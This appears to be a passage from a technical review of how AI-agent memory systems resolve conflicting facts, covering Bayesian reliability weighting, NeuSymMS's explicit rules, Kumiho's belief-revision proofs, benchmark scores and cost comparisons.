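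The Bayesian version did no better than the latest-value version. A language-model judge accepted 69.6% of its answers and 72.5% of the other's, while a stricter measure based on shared words scored them 36.8 and 36.3 respectively. The Bayesian update appears to have made no difference because LoCoMo seldom contains contradictory evidence of varying quality. When a resolution step changes nothing, the memory may already resolve conflicts, or the test may contain few of them.

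Nous had also been giving every statement the same weight. Singh added a component that estimated each statement's reliability from its wording. Definite statements received an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. Suppose the memory gives Leeds a probability of 0.9 as someone's home and York 0.1. After "she has definitely moved to York", the probability of York becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 0.68$$

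If the statement is "I think she may be in York", with a reliability of 0.23, the same calculation gives 0.03. The hedged statement makes York less likely than before, even though a hesitant report is usually weak evidence for a claim. With only two possible values, any reliability below 0.5 has this effect.

Singh then wrote five groups of short scenarios, 60 in all, in which a fact changed or someone contradicted it. In the four groups where confident statements tended to be true, the reliability-weighted memory got every answer right. Keeping the latest value got 67%, and a language model that read all the statements in order got 90%. In the fifth group, where the true statement was hedged and the false one confident, the reliability-weighted memory got 0% and keeping the latest value got 42%.

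So probabilities help if the system has a good indication of which statements to trust. Wording may be an adequate indication when people talk about their own lives, although Singh's scenarios were synthetic and he has not yet tested real dialogue. It is probably a poor indication for an assistant's own advice, because a language model can recommend magnesium confidently after no research and sound cautious after reading the evidence carefully.

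### Explicit rules

*NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) uses rules written by a person to resolve conflicts. A small language model turns each exchange into facts with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "user, works at, Google". An expert system, the program that applies the rules, then compares the new facts with the stored ones.

If a relation can have only one value at a time, as with an employer, the latest value replaces the earlier one. If it can have several, as with languages, the system keeps them all. When a statement says that something has ended, the system removes the old fact, so "My cat died" leads it to retract the entry for a cat named Whiskers. Because the rules are explicit and the system records a reason for each decision, a developer can see why an entry disappeared.

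One of the worked examples also shows how a predictable rule can produce a mistake. A user whose stored home is Menlo Park says, "I just started a new job at Google in Mountain View." The language model extracts "lives in Mountain View" with a confidence of 0.85, and the rules replace the old address. But the user said only where the job is. The two towns are within an easy commute, and a person reading the sentence would have left the address alone.

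The rules also fire only when two facts share a subject and a relation. "Commutes by bike" and "has a leg in a cast" share only the subject, so the system would keep both. STALE tests this kind of conflict, but Sultan and colleagues leave all quantitative evaluation, including benchmarks, to future work. NeuSymMS is therefore evidence that such a system can be built, but its accuracy has not been measured.

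### What a proof can guarantee

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, makes the most ambitious formal claims. He describes Kumiho, a system his company sells, which never overwrites an entry. It adds a new version and moves a pointer to mark it as current. Kumiho also links conclusions to the entries they depend on, so when an entry changes, it can find the conclusions that may need review.

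Park reports proofs that Kumiho's operations satisfy the basic AGM requirements for revision, including that the new information is accepted and the result is consistent. He also reports proofs of two conditions that stop a system from discarding beliefs without reason. He rejects recovery, the rule that would restore the beliefs in Cleopatra's son and daughter, and leaves two further AGM requirements open. The results hold for a deliberately simple logic of subject–relation–value facts.

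He then ran 49 automated scenarios, including rapid revisions and long chains of dependencies, and Kumiho passed all of them. This is evidence that the program follows its specification, but not that a language model will extract the right facts from a conversation or that the specification is what a user needs. In a logic this simple, a cycling habit and a broken leg are consistent unless someone has recorded a link between them. A proof of consistency also doesn't guarantee that the better-supported belief survives. Revision must accept the new item, so the guess about network timeouts would still replace the finding about the database port.

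Kumiho's strongest benchmark result is 93.3% on LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether a system recalls an unstated constraint when a later request uses quite different words, rather than whether it resolves conflicts. When the LoCoMo-Plus team repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s, still far above the best published baseline of 45.7%. Park credits the result to better indexing, such as storing imagined future situations alongside each memory, and to selecting among retrieved versions. He also attributes 78% of the failures to the answering model making something up despite having the right memory, which belief revision in the store would not prevent.

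### What the extra steps cost

Wang and colleagues measured costs for three systems on their 50 cases. The figures include every call to a language model, from storing the history to producing the answer:

| System | Tokens per case | Seconds per case | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 3,500 | 45.0 | 13.1 |
| StateGraph | 12,500 | 92.0 | 79.5 |
| CUPMEM, rebuilt | 90,600 | 340.6 | 64.3 |

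StateGraph took about twice as long as ordinary retrieval, and CUPMEM took over seven times as long. CUPMEM is so slow because a language model has to judge many old entries each time something new arrives. StateGraph is faster because it first narrows the entries to likely dependencies. If the system did this work between sessions, a user wouldn't have to wait five minutes for an answer, but a conflict could then remain until the work was done.

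Chao and colleagues estimate that CUPMEM costs about $0.37 for each history of 50 sessions, including the three test questions. That is less than a cent per session, but the total would be large for a company with hundreds of millions of users. LightMem cost about $0.02 and scored 17.8% on STALE, while A-mem cost $0.38 and scored 5.1%, so a higher cost doesn't mean that the money goes toward resolving conflicts.

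The other teams report less about cost. BeliefMem used fewer tokens per answer on LoCoMo than the stronger systems it was compared with, but its designers say that writing and merging entries costs more than in a memory that stores single conclusions. Park reports a total cost of about $14 for 401 LoCoMo-Plus questions. NeuSymMS needs one cheap model call to extract facts and runs its rules locally, which should make it the least expensive, but Sultan and colleagues give no measurements.

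### The assistant's own advice

None of these trials tests whether a system detects that its advice contradicts advice it gave in an earlier session. CUPMEM tracks the user's circumstances. NeuSymMS can store facts about an agent, but it puts only facts about the user into the prompt, so a record that the assistant had once advised against magnesium, for example, would never reach the model.

Other designs do more to represent an agent's commitments. Kumiho links an agent's decisions to the evidence behind them, although Park has not yet tested this on work passed between several agents. He also describes Hindsight, a 2025 system that stores opinions separately from facts and adjusts its confidence in those opinions as evidence arrives. The results he cites for Hindsight come from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, general memory benchmarks that don't measure whether it revises an opinion for a good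 reason.

StateGraph comes closest, because it recognizes that an agent's pending plans can lose their support. If the user's flight rules out the 3 p.m. review, the system should send the plan back for revision instead of booking the meeting. Of the 50 test cases, 36 involve a consequence for some action, but Wang and colleagues left those results out because they could no longer reconstruct the calculations from their records.

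StateGraph's check on each dependency would suit the magnesium case well, provided the store held both the recommendation and the trial it was based on.
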